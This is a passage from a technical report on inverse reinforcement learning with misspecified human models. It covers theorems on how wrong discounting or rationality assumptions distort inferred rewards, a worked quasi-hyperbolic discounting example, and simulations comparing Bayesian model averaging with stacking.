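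In an example from the paper, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $a^\theta (1-a)^{1-\theta}$. Small numbers are best when $\theta$ is near 0, and large numbers are best when it is near 1. Suppose the observer sees the single choice 0.99 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1, when it is actually near 0. The inference is wrong because people with $\theta$ near 0 are a billion times as likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.99 as the observer's model predicts. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, the KL divergence between their actual behaviour and the model is only about 0.00001 nats.

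This person would choose a number in the interval about six times in ten million, so the dataset is "likely" only in the sense that it lies at the peak of a density. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. The construction also requires a dataset fixed in advance. In a large random sample from the same person, almost no numbers would fall in the interval, and the estimate would be about right. Theorem 2 is therefore a warning about particular datasets and has little bearing on the pseudo-true reward.

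### A bound that depends on curvature

The positive result, Theorem 3, assumes that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameter. For a smooth model, this means that there is some $c > 0$ such that, for every situation $s$, every action $a$ and every direction $u$ of length 1 in which the parameter can move,

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} \log \pi(a \mid s; \theta + t u) \le -c$$

In words, the log probability of each action bends downwards, as the reward parameter changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. If this holds for both the assumed model and the person, then

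$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \tfrac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)$$

The expectation on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person meets. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

The last step of the published proof averages over behaviour under the estimated reward, although the data come from the true one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument avoids the problem and needs only the assumed model to be log-concave. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the model's predictions at reward $\theta$. The pseudo-true reward $\tilde\theta$ minimises $K$, and $K$ bends upwards with curvature at least $c$. Hence

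$$\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|^2 \le K(\theta^*) - K(\tilde\theta) \le K(\theta^*)$$

The middle expression is how much the model's fit improves when it moves from the true reward to a wrong one. The observer can't calculate this improvement without knowing the true reward. A small $K(\tilde\theta)$, which means that the fitted model predicts well, doesn't limit this improvement.

The constant $c$ matters as much as the divergence. Suppose a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ describes choices between two options but leaves out a habit, which adds to the log odds of the first option. If the person values the options equally and the habit adds 1, she takes the first option 73% of the time and the observer infers that it is worth 1 more to her. The divergence at the true reward is 0.11 nats. Suppose instead that she values the first option by 6 more and the habit adds 2. At the true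 reward, the model gives the first option a probability of 99.75%, and she takes it 99.97% of the time. The divergence is about 75 times smaller, at 0.0015 nats, but the error in the reward has doubled to 2. When a choice is nearly certain, $c$ is close to zero, because even a large change in how strongly the person prefers the option barely changes how often she takes it.

Log-concavity also means that, as a single reward parameter $\theta$ rises, the probability of an action may rise and then fall but may not fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem on a 3-by-3 grid that breaks this rule. From the centre cell, going up is optimal when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Two separate ranges of $\theta$ therefore explain a move up, and a slight change in the model could shift the best estimate from one range to the other.

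The condition also fails in any situation where the reward does not affect the choice, because the log probability is then flat. The argument with $K$ still holds if some situations are like this, because it requires curvature only on average, but it fails if two rewards predict the same behaviour everywhere. Hong and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that a single reward fits best.

For two specific errors, they bound the divergence itself. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors $\gamma^*$ and $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

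$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a reward. A similar bound covers wrong beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. These bounds show that the divergence vanishes with the error in the model, but they can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 167 nats. A model that chose among the five actions at random would never be more than 1.6 nats from the truth. In their simulations the reward error did shrink as the model improved, so the bounds may be more pessimistic than typical cases deserve.

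### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which kinds of wrong model still lead to the right reward. They treat a human model as a function from rewards to policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The observer assumes $f$, the person follows $g$, and with unlimited data the observer learns some reward $R_H$ for which

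$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The wrong model here reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, so nothing in the data would reveal that it is wrong.

The paper uses two standards for a correct inference. The weaker requires $R_H$ to have the same optimal policies as the true reward $R^*$, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, *potential shaping*, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$. The third shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

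They apply these standards to three common models. The optimal model assumes people never make mistakes. The Boltzmann model is the one generally used. *Maximal causal entropy* assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | No guarantee even if the model is correct |
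| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong rationality coefficient only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. Someone who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random does not follow the Boltzmann rule, but an observer who assumes they do will still learn a reward with the right optimal policies. This guarantee does not cover the smoker who wishes to quit, because the smoker's most likely action is not the best one.

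### Wrong discounting and wrong beliefs

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how actions change the situation. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model whose predictions stay the same under the harmless reward changes described above, a class that includes most natural models. A wrong discount factor causes trouble because a given potential shaping is harmless only at one discount factor.

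Suppose a person can accept an offer that brings 995 now and costs 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the offer is worth $995 - 990 = 5$ to her. An observer who assumes 0.98 can explain her behaviour exactly with a gain of 985 and the same cost, because $985 - 980$ is also 5. But at her real discount factor, the inferred offer is worth $985 - 990 = -5$, and a helper who used it would refuse the offer on her behalf. A gain of 5 with no later cost would fit her behaviour equally well and give the right advice, so the observer cannot tell from her decision which reward is correct.

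*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had thought that it would presumably give a similar reward. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards by removing the parts that don't affect how they rank policies, scaling what remains to length 1, and taking half the Euclidean distance. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. The same holds for any error about how the environment responds to actions.

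These are worst cases over all possible rewards. In the example above, the 0.01 error in the discount factor matters because it changes the value of the later cost by 10, while the whole offer is worth only 5. Had the gain and the cost been around 10, the error would have changed the value by 0.1. The bad cases therefore involve large gains and losses at different times that nearly cancel out. Paying for a gym membership and studying for a degree are somewhat like this, but it is an empirical question how much of what people want has this structure.

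Another theorem in the 2024 paper is harsher, but I think its practical force is easier to discount. No continuous human model can guarantee any bound below 1 on the distance between rewards when the observed behaviour changes slightly. Imagine two people who take the first of two options 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1 because the measure ignores how strong a preference is. If both people are nearly indifferent, confusing them does almost no harm. But near-even choices can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily, and then the mistake is serious.

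The 2024 paper also criticises the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Doubling a reward moves it a long way by that measure without changing how it ranks policies, whereas a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. This is a good objection if the aim is to find the best policy for one person, but the scale of a reward matters when a helper has to weigh it against a cost or against what somebody else wants. The two sets of results are compatible because Theorem 3 covers families of rewards in which every change in the reward has a visible effect on behaviour, while Skalse and Abate's negative results depend on changes that have little or no visible effect.

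### People who do not discount exponentially

The results so far compare one exponential discount factor with another. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose preferences change over time, such as hyperbolic discounters. Besides the Naive and Sophisticated types, it considers a *resolute* agent, which sticks to the plan it preferred at the start.

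In their gym example, buying a membership has a payoff of $-1$, exercising has a payoff of $-16$, and enjoying the results afterwards has a payoff of $30$. The agent weights a payoff $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$. At the start, buying and exercising is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so this is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so going home is better. The resolute agent buys and exercises, the Naive one buys and goes home, and the Sophisticated one never buys.

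Even if the observer knows that the agent is Naive and knows its discount function, a different reward explains its behaviour just as well. Under this reward, buying the membership is worth 1, exercising is worth −1, and the results are worth 0. As under the original reward, the agent values buying 1 more than going home at the start, and values exercising 1 less than going home once it has the membership. A noisy version of the Naive agent would therefore choose with the same probabilities under both rewards. Yet a patient helper, with a discount factor of 0.99, would encourage exercise under the original reward and advise against it under the other.

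Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. For each reward, another produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is a discount factor that matches the person's discounting over the first step, which would be 0.5 for the gym agent. So even if a library contains the true human model and gives it all the weight, the person's behaviour may not determine what a patient helper should do. Skalse and Abate leave the effects of assuming a wrong discount function to later work.

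### Demonstrations in several environments

More varied observations can remove some of this ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They cite earlier proofs that two environments are enough to identify the reward if their dynamics differ sufficiently and the expert follows the assumed model. With their method, the loss from acting on the learned reward is roughly proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations.

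An appendix extends the result to experts who do not quite follow the model. The bound becomes, up to constant factors,

$$\text{loss from the learned reward} \;\lesssim\; \text{estimation error} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the most that the expert's own behaviour falls short of the best possible, judged by the true reward, in any of the environments. The estimation error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ does not. A learner who copies what a flawed expert seems to want can thus end up about as flawed as the expert.

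The bound is reassuring if the flaws are small, but it rests on the strong assumption that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour exactly in every environment. This holds for an expert who is noisier than the model predicts, because extra noise is equivalent to a smaller reward, but generally not for a hyperbolic discounter. The discounter who switches from \$110 to \$100 as the payments draw near seems to value \$100 more in one environment and \$110 more in the other, and no single reward close to the truth accounts for both choices.

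### Behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

All these theorems take the human model as given. Skalse and Abate summarise the theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) as showing that an observer cannot learn both the human model and the reward from a single dataset by choosing the simplest combination that fits the behaviour.

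Behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. A person who puts off a chore every evening may be perfectly rational and want to put it off. She may instead be perfectly anti-rational, always doing the opposite of what is best for her, and want to get it done. Or she may want nothing and act from habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, and accounts of all three kinds can be constructed for any behaviour.

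Preferring simpler accounts doesn't help much, because all three are short. Adding a few lines to the shortest computer program that reproduces her behaviour turns it into any of them, since the reward can be "1 for doing what the program does", the negative of that, or zero everywhere. No other account can be much shorter than the program, because any human model and reward that together reproduce her behaviour are themselves a program for it. The three absurd accounts are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible account. A realistic account, which has to specify both what she wants and how she goes wrong, may well be longer.

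One reply is that observers know more than this. Nobody seriously believes that people always do the worst thing they can, and a library of a few plausible human models excludes that possibility. Skalse and Abate formalise this reply for rewards. If the true reward belongs to some restricted set with probability $1-\delta$, the learner searches only that set, and the human model tolerates the error within the set, then the inferred reward is right with probability at least $1-\delta$. For instance, if only one transition earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters. The reply is sound, but it requires knowledge from a source other than the behaviour, and the true reward has to belong to the restricted set.

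The other reply is to collect different data. Observing people in new environments can help distinguish a patient person from an impatient one, because the two react differently when a deadline moves. However, a rational person and an anti-rational one with the opposite reward behave the same in every environment. Distinguishing them takes another kind of evidence about the reward, such as what the person says she regrets, or a task where the researcher already knows what she values. Such evidence also requires assumptions, since people misreport what they want. These assumptions may still be easier to defend than a complete model of how someone makes decisions, and they are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

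### What the average inherits from its models

Averaging cannot recover a reward that all the component models miss. The averaged posterior assigns the neighbourhood of the true reward a weighted average of the probabilities that the separate models assign to it. If every model that keeps its weight assigns almost no probability to that neighbourhood, so does the average. A model that predicts behaviour badly loses weight even if it infers the right reward, and it then has little effect on the average.

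The spread between the models is a poor guide as well if they share an error. Write the mean estimate under model $k$ as $m_k = r^* + b + e_k$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_k$ is the model's own error. The disagreement term in the variance of the average is then

$$\sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2 = \sum_k w_k (e_k - \bar e)^2$$

The shared error $b$ has disappeared. Suppose the true reward is 1 and three equally weighted models estimate 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average is 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the true reward is more than seven standard deviations away. The models agree here because they all make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the average look certain.

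Partly shared errors have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose five equally weighted models have errors with mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.9. The expected variance across the models is $0.08\sigma^2$, but the expected squared error of their average is $0.92\sigma^2$. Comparing square roots, the spread understates the typical error by a factor of about 3.4. If the errors were independent, the two figures would be $0.8\sigma^2$ and $0.2\sigma^2$, and the spread would overstate the error.

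High correlation seems more likely for human models, because researchers tend to build them from the same parts. A library might contain ten models that describe noise differently but all assume that the person knows how her environment works, or that she discounts at 0.99. Skalse and Abate show that a small error in either assumption has no guaranteed limit on its effect. Adding an eleventh description of noise would not make the average any more likely to include the true reward.

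### Why stacking cannot tell which reward is right

Stacking often avoids weight collapse, but its score depends on the inferred reward only through the predicted actions. Pairs of human model and reward that predict the same behaviour therefore get the same score, even if one reward is correct and the other is its opposite. The same is true of any other score that depends only on predictions of behaviour, including the marginal likelihood. Testing on held-out actions does not help, because a wrong model that satisfies $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$ predicts those actions as well as the true one.

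In the earlier example, a person puts off a chore on 80% of evenings. Under a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, this implies that putting it off is worth 1.39 more to her than doing it. Under another model, which includes a habit of postponing that adds 2.39 to the log odds, it implies that doing the chore is worth 1 more. Both models predict 80%, so the score gives no reason to prefer either, even though they imply opposite preferences about doing the chore.

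An observer could try to tell the plain model from the habit model by sending reminders that interrupt the habit. The plain model predicts that she will still postpone on 80% of those evenings, while the habit model predicts 27%. Suppose the habit model has the right reward, but a reminder only halves the habit, so she postpones on 55% of the evenings with reminders. If ordinary evenings are so much more common that the reminders barely change either model's reward estimate, stacking gives about 0.53 of the weight to the plain model and 0.47 to the habit model, because that mixture predicts 55%. The averaged estimate is that postponing is worth 0.25 more to her than doing the chore, when doing the chore is actually worth 1 more. BMA does worse, because the plain model is closer to her behaviour by about 0.012 nats per reminder, and after 500 reminders the odds in favour of the model with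 the wrong preference are more than 300 to 1.

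## A calculated example with two models of discounting

The person being modelled and the models themselves determine how quickly the uncertainty in an average over wrong models shrinks, and how far from the truth the average ends up. A hypothetical example shows both, with figures calculated for this report rather than taken from a published study.

### The person and the models

A person repeatedly chooses between 1 unit of something now and an item that arrives after 1, 2 or 3 days, with each delay making up a third of the choices. The item is worth $R$ to her at the moment she gets it, and the observer wants to know $R$. She follows the Boltzmann rule with a rationality coefficient of 1, so her log odds of waiting are

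$$\log \frac{P(\text{wait})}{P(\text{take 1 now})} = R\,d(t) - 1$$

where $d(t)$ is the weight she gives to something $t$ days away. Each choice is final, so it makes no difference whether she foresees her own impatience.

The truth is $R = 3$ with $d(t) = 0.72 \times (5/6)^t$. This is *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, a formula that *Temptation* (2024) credits to Laibson (1997). Anything delayed loses 28% of its value at once, and then a sixth of what remains for each day of delay. Economists call the factor 0.72 *present bias* and usually write it as $\beta$, but it is $b$ below because $\beta$ already stands for the rationality coefficient.

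The observer's library has two human models, and neither includes this sudden drop:

- an exponential model with $d(t) = 0.9^t$
- a hyperbolic model with $d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t)$

Both models use the correct choice rule and leave only $R$ to be inferred. Libraries like this are common in research on delayed rewards. For example, *Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity* fits exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves with the same logistic choice rule. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* reports no consensus on which form best describes people. Fixing the discount rates in advance is a simplification, but Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists often treat the discount factor as known too.

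Each model's pseudo-true reward solves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{3} d(t)\,\big[p_t - q_t(R)\big] = 0$$

where $p_t$ is her true probability of waiting $t$ days and $q_t(R)$ is the model's prediction. The solutions are 1.87 for the exponential model and 2.23 for the hyperbolic one. Her chances of waiting and the fitted predictions are:

| Delay | Truth ($R = 3$) | Exponential ($R = 1.87$) | Hyperbolic ($R = 2.23$) |
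|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 69.0% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| 2 days | 62.2% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| 3 days | 56.2% | 59.0% | 56.9% |

The KL divergences are about 0.00103 nats per choice for the exponential model and 0.00004 for the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model predicts her behaviour almost perfectly, yet its estimate of her reward is about a quarter too low. Its weights on the three delays are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.57, about a third higher than her true weights of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42, so a reward about three quarters as large produces nearly the same choices.

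### The averaged posterior

Suppose the observer gives the two models equal prior probability and uses the same flat prior on $R$ under both. If she waits exactly as often as her true probabilities imply, the log odds in favour of the hyperbolic model after $n$ choices are approximately

$$0.00099\,n + 0.18$$

The slope is the difference between the two divergences. The constant comes from the flat prior, which favours the hyperbolic model. Under that model, smaller weights make her choices less sensitive to $R$, so a 20% wider range of rewards fits them well.

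Approximating the posterior within each model by a normal distribution gives these averages:

| Choices | Weight of hyperbolic model | Mean of $R$ | Standard deviation | Distance of the truth from the mean, in standard deviations | Share of variance due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 2.08 | 0.34 | 2.7 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 74% |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 2.23 | 0.03 | 25 | under 1% |

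After 1,000 choices, averaging adds doubt about whether $R$ is near 1.87 or near 2.23. This makes the average look considerably more cautious than the hyperbolic model alone, which would have a standard deviation of 0.10 and would place the truth 7.9 standard deviations away. But the average gives a reward of 3 or more a probability of roughly half a percent after 100 choices, and less than one in a trillion after 1,000.

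After 10,000 choices, the disagreement has also disappeared. A helper who could buy the item for 2.5 units for immediate use would confidently refuse, although it is worth 3 to her.

### How much depends on luck

Real records vary around their expected frequencies. After 1,000 choices, the log odds between the two models have an expected value of 1.17 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. The exponential model therefore comes out ahead in about one record in six, even though it is the worse model. The hyperbolic model's weight is 0.49 when the log odds are one standard deviation below their expected value, and 0.91 when they are one above. After 10,000 choices the standard deviation is 3.8, but the expected log odds are about 10, so the exponential model leads in only about 0.4% of records.

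As in the earlier coin example, this variation grows with the difference between the two models' predictions. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) derive the variance of the log odds for pairs of linear regression models with the same assumed noise. If that noise level is correct, the part of the variance that reflects the difference between the models' best approximations is twice the KL divergence between those approximations. This part does not depend directly on how far the models are from the truth. The relationship is much the same for the two discounting models, where the divergence between fitted predictions is about 0.00072 nats per choice and the variance of the log odds is about 0.00144 per choice.

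A lucky record does little for the reward estimate. It can shift weight between 1.87 and 2.23, and both are far too low.

### Stacking reaches the same model

Stacking cannot improve on the hyperbolic model here, because the two models' errors do not offset each other. Both models predict too little waiting at 1 day and too much at 3 days, and the exponential model's errors are larger. Their errors have opposite signs only at 2 days, where both are tiny.

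To check this, let $q_H$ and $q_E$ be the probabilities that the fitted hyperbolic and exponential models give to the action she takes. If the hyperbolic model has all the weight, moving a small amount of it to the exponential model changes the expected score in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q_E}{q_H}\right] - 1 \approx -0.00026$$

The change is negative, and the score is a concave function of the weights, so no mixture scores higher than the hyperbolic model alone. With enough data, stacking therefore gives the hyperbolic model all the weight, as BMA does, and infers a reward of 2.23.

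Stacking takes longer to drop the exponential model, because the penalty for keeping some weight on it is so small. In about four in ten records of 1,000 choices, chance variation leaves the exponential model with some weight. This widens the reward posterior, but again on the wrong side, between 1.87 and 2.23.

### Adding the true model

Suppose the observer adds the true discount function, $0.72 \times (5/6)^t$, to the library and again infers only $R$. The true model's advantage over the hyperbolic one averages 0.00004 nats per choice, so its expected lead reaches 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1, only after about 130,000 choices. The log odds then have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the hyperbolic model would still be ahead in roughly one in eighteen records of that length.

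No one is likely to collect that many choices from one person in an experiment. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol*, a study of discounting over several sessions, used 24,277 choices from all its participants. With 24,277 choices, the true model's expected advantage in fit is less than 1 nat.

Including the true model improves the reward posterior long before the data can identify that model. After 1,000 choices, the expected weights are about 0.52 for the true model, 0.37 for the hyperbolic model and 0.11 for the exponential one. The true model leads mostly because of the flat prior, which favours it for the same reason that it favoured the hyperbolic model over the exponential one. The averaged reward is 2.59 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the true reward is less than one standard deviation away. Slow learning about the models is useful here because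 it keeps the posterior uncertain about the reward.

This version of the example makes the observer's task easier, because the observer happens to add the exact value of $b$. An observer who knew only that people are present-biased would have to infer both $b$ and $R$. These choices depend only on the product $bR$, so the observer could not separate the two.

### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

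Fixing the exponential model's discount rate at 0.9 may seem to be the mistake. Suppose the observer instead infers the rate from the choices, along with $R$. With a daily factor of 5/6 and a reward of 2.16, the model gives

$$2.16 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t = 3 \times 0.72 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t$$

at every delay. Its predictions now match her behaviour exactly, and its KL divergence is zero. The inferred reward is still 28% too low, and slightly further from the truth than the hyperbolic model's estimate.

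The extra parameter makes the posterior wider without moving it towards the truth. After 1,000 choices the standard deviation of $R$ is about 0.23, compared with 0.08 when the rate was fixed. The true reward is still more than three standard deviations away, and after 10,000 choices it is more than ten away.

The freed model and the true one predict the same choices at these rewards, so no check on these choices can reveal the error. Observers commonly fix the scale of rewards by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. In the example, the observer does know the value of the immediate unit, but not how much less a delayed item counts.

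Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) that, for a broad class of choice problems, any combination of present bias and discount factor can reproduce a person's choice probabilities exactly. Once one option's utility is set to zero, each combination fits with exactly one set of utilities for the others. In the example, however, the item has the same reward at every delay, so we can infer the factor of 5/6 from how her willingness to wait declines from day to day, but we still cannot infer $b$.

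How much this matters depends on what she is waiting for. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, covering 86 studies, estimates present bias at 0.938 for money and 0.750 (95% interval 0.643 to 0.857) for other rewards. The example's 0.72 is therefore realistic for goods other than money. Since the freed exponential model's estimate is $bR$ instead of $R$, it would be about 6% too low for money and 25% too low for other rewards at these average values.

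These averages could also help correct the estimate. An observer who assumed $b = 0.75$ would infer a reward of $2.16/0.75 = 2.88$, close to the truth. But an average over studies may not fit this person, and an observer who used the figure for money would infer 2.30.

### Choices between two delayed options

The error becomes visible if both options are delayed. Suppose every choice moves back by one day, so that she chooses between 1 unit tomorrow and the item after 2, 3 or 4 days. Present bias now reduces the value of both options. Her log odds of waiting for the item are

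$$3 \times 0.72 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t - 0.72 \times \tfrac{5}{6}$$

whereas the exponential model, with the values it inferred before, predicts

$$2.16 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t - \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The two formulas agree about the item but not about the unit she could have tomorrow, which counts for 0.60 to her and 0.83 according to the model. Her chances of waiting are:

| Days between the options | 1 unit today (truth and model) | 1 unit tomorrow (truth) | 1 unit tomorrow (model) |
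|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 65.7% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 56.2% | 60.9% | 55.2% |

The model predicts that the extra day will make her slightly less willing to wait for the item, because discounting shrinks the difference between the options. But she becomes more willing, because the smaller option is no longer immediate. The divergence is about 0.006 nats per choice, or roughly 160 times the hyperbolic model's divergence on the original choices.

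This figure assumes that the exponential model keeps its earlier estimates. If the observer instead fits the model to a record with equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the daily factor rises to about 0.87, which reduces the model's error. Its divergence is then about 0.0016 nats per choice. With such a record, it takes about 3,000 choices for the true model to fit better than the exponential model by 5 nats, and about 5,000 for it to fit better than the hyperbolic one by the same margin, instead of 130,000.

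Experimenters already use designs of this kind. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), participants choose between today and one month from now, and then between one month and seven months from now. The two sets of answers give each person's present bias and long-run discount factor. Abbring and colleagues recommend a similar strategy for economists who work with observed behaviour. In their simulations of a three-period model, the product of present bias and the discount factor is easy to estimate precisely, but each one alone is not, because the restrictions economists usually rely on do not capture preference reversals well.

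The new choices do not correct the exponential model's reward estimate, which is still about 2.15 when the observer fits the model to both kinds of choice. The poor fit shows that the exponential model is wrong, but the observer can recover a reward of 3 only by adding a model that allows for present bias.

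## Statistical simulations and reanalyses of averaging over wrong models

Statisticians have tested averaging over wrong models on simulated data, published datasets and libraries of programs written by language models. In a simulation, researchers can measure how far the average is from the truth. They can't do this with published data, where the truth is unknown, but they can resample the data and check whether the weights stay the same. Nearly all these studies evaluate predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about inferred rewards.

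### Eight normal distributions

In the simplest simulation, Yao and colleagues draw data from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and average over eight candidate models, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). The candidates have no free parameters and start with equal probability.

The nearest candidates are N(3, 1) and N(4, 1). After $n$ observations with mean $\bar y$, the log odds in favour of N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) are $n(3.5 - \bar y)$, with mean $0.1n$. With 15 observations the odds are typically about 4.5 to 1, though they favour N(4, 1) in 35% of records. With 200 observations the odds are typically 485 million to 1, but they still favour N(4, 1) in 8% of records. As $n$ grows, the weight on N(3, 1) tends to 1.

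Stacking ends up putting about 0.62 of the weight on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1). This mixture has a KL divergence of 0.011 nats from the true distribution, compared with 0.080 for N(3, 1) alone. Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times and scored each method on 200 new observations. Stacking predicted better than BMA except in extremely small samples.

Suppose the unknown mean stands for a person's reward. BMA eventually puts nearly all its probability on a reward of 3. Stacking gives an average of 3.38, which is almost right, although it assigns no probability to any value other than 3 and 4. The average is close because the true value lies between two candidates, which is not the case in the discounting example.

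The mixture is also too wide, with a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. No set of weights avoids this, because N(3.4, 1) is not a mixture of the candidates. An older method, stacking of means, does worse. It chooses weights that minimise the squared error of the average prediction, so it scores 0.6 on N(3, 1) and 0.4 on N(4, 1) the same as 0.52 on N(1, 1) and 0.48 on N(6, 1), because both mixtures have a mean of 3.4. In the simulations, its point predictions were good, but its predictive distribution was broad and oddly shaped.

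### Adding copies of a model

Yao and colleagues then keep the sample at 15 observations and add more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the library. Each copy gets its own share of prior probability, so BMA moves towards N(4, 1) and predicts worse. Stacking's predictions hardly change, because the copies don't make any new mixtures possible.

At the typical odds of 4.5 to 1, N(3, 1) outweighs four copies of N(4, 1) combined, but not five. More data would offset the effect of the copies, since ten of them give N(4, 1) an advantage of only 2.3 nats, which 23 observations cancel on average.

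This mistake is easy to make with human models. Suppose an observer considers four exponential discounters with different descriptions of noise and one hyperbolic discounter, and gives all five the same prior probability. The observer has started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of exponential discounting, probably without meaning to. Yao and colleagues mention one remedy, "dilution priors", which give less prior probability to models that resemble one another.

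### Fifteen predictors, without and with the true model

In a larger simulation by Yao and colleagues, the outcome depends on fifteen predictors. In the M-open version, each of the fifteen candidate models uses only one predictor. They compare seven ways of choosing or combining the models, with samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions. Stacking predicts best, even in small samples. BMA predicts better than every method that selects a single model, but this advantage disappears as its weight concentrates on one model.

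Even stacking cannot reproduce the truth in this case, because the outcome depends on the sum of fifteen effects, whereas a mixture behaves as if one predictor mattered for some observations and another for the rest. Mixtures of models of human behaviour have the same problem. If a person is both impatient and forgetful every evening, a mixture of an impatient model and a forgetful model describes somebody who is impatient on some evenings and forgetful on others. Yao and colleagues prefer one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases, and they recommend stacking when building such a model is impractical.

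In the M-closed version, the first model uses the first predictor, the second uses the first two, and so on, so the fifteenth model is the true one. In the larger samples, almost every method puts all its weight on the true model. Surprisingly, BMA does not, and it predicts worse than the others.

This happens because each coefficient has a normal prior with standard deviation 10, while the true coefficients range only from about 0.11 to 0.76. As an earlier section explained, a wide prior lowers a model's marginal likelihood, and the penalty is greatest for the largest model because it has the most coefficients. With 200 observations, adding the fifteenth predictor improves the fit by about 2 nats on average but adds a penalty of about 5 nats.

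Yao and colleagues describe BMA's poor performance as asymptotic, which seems too strong, because the improvement in fit from an extra predictor eventually outgrows the penalty for including it. The simulation stops at 200 observations. With these coefficients, the improvement from the fifteenth predictor should exceed its penalty after roughly 750, or roughly 360 if the prior had a standard deviation of 1. BMA would then find the true model.

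This result makes it less reassuring for an observer to have the true human model in the library. BMA's guarantee in the M-closed case holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior. If the prior allows rewards far larger than any real person's, the true human model can lose to a simpler wrong one for hundreds of choices.

### How stacking computes left-out predictions

The direct way to score left-out actions is to fit every model $n$ times, which is slow. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once to the whole record and correct for the action that should have been left out.

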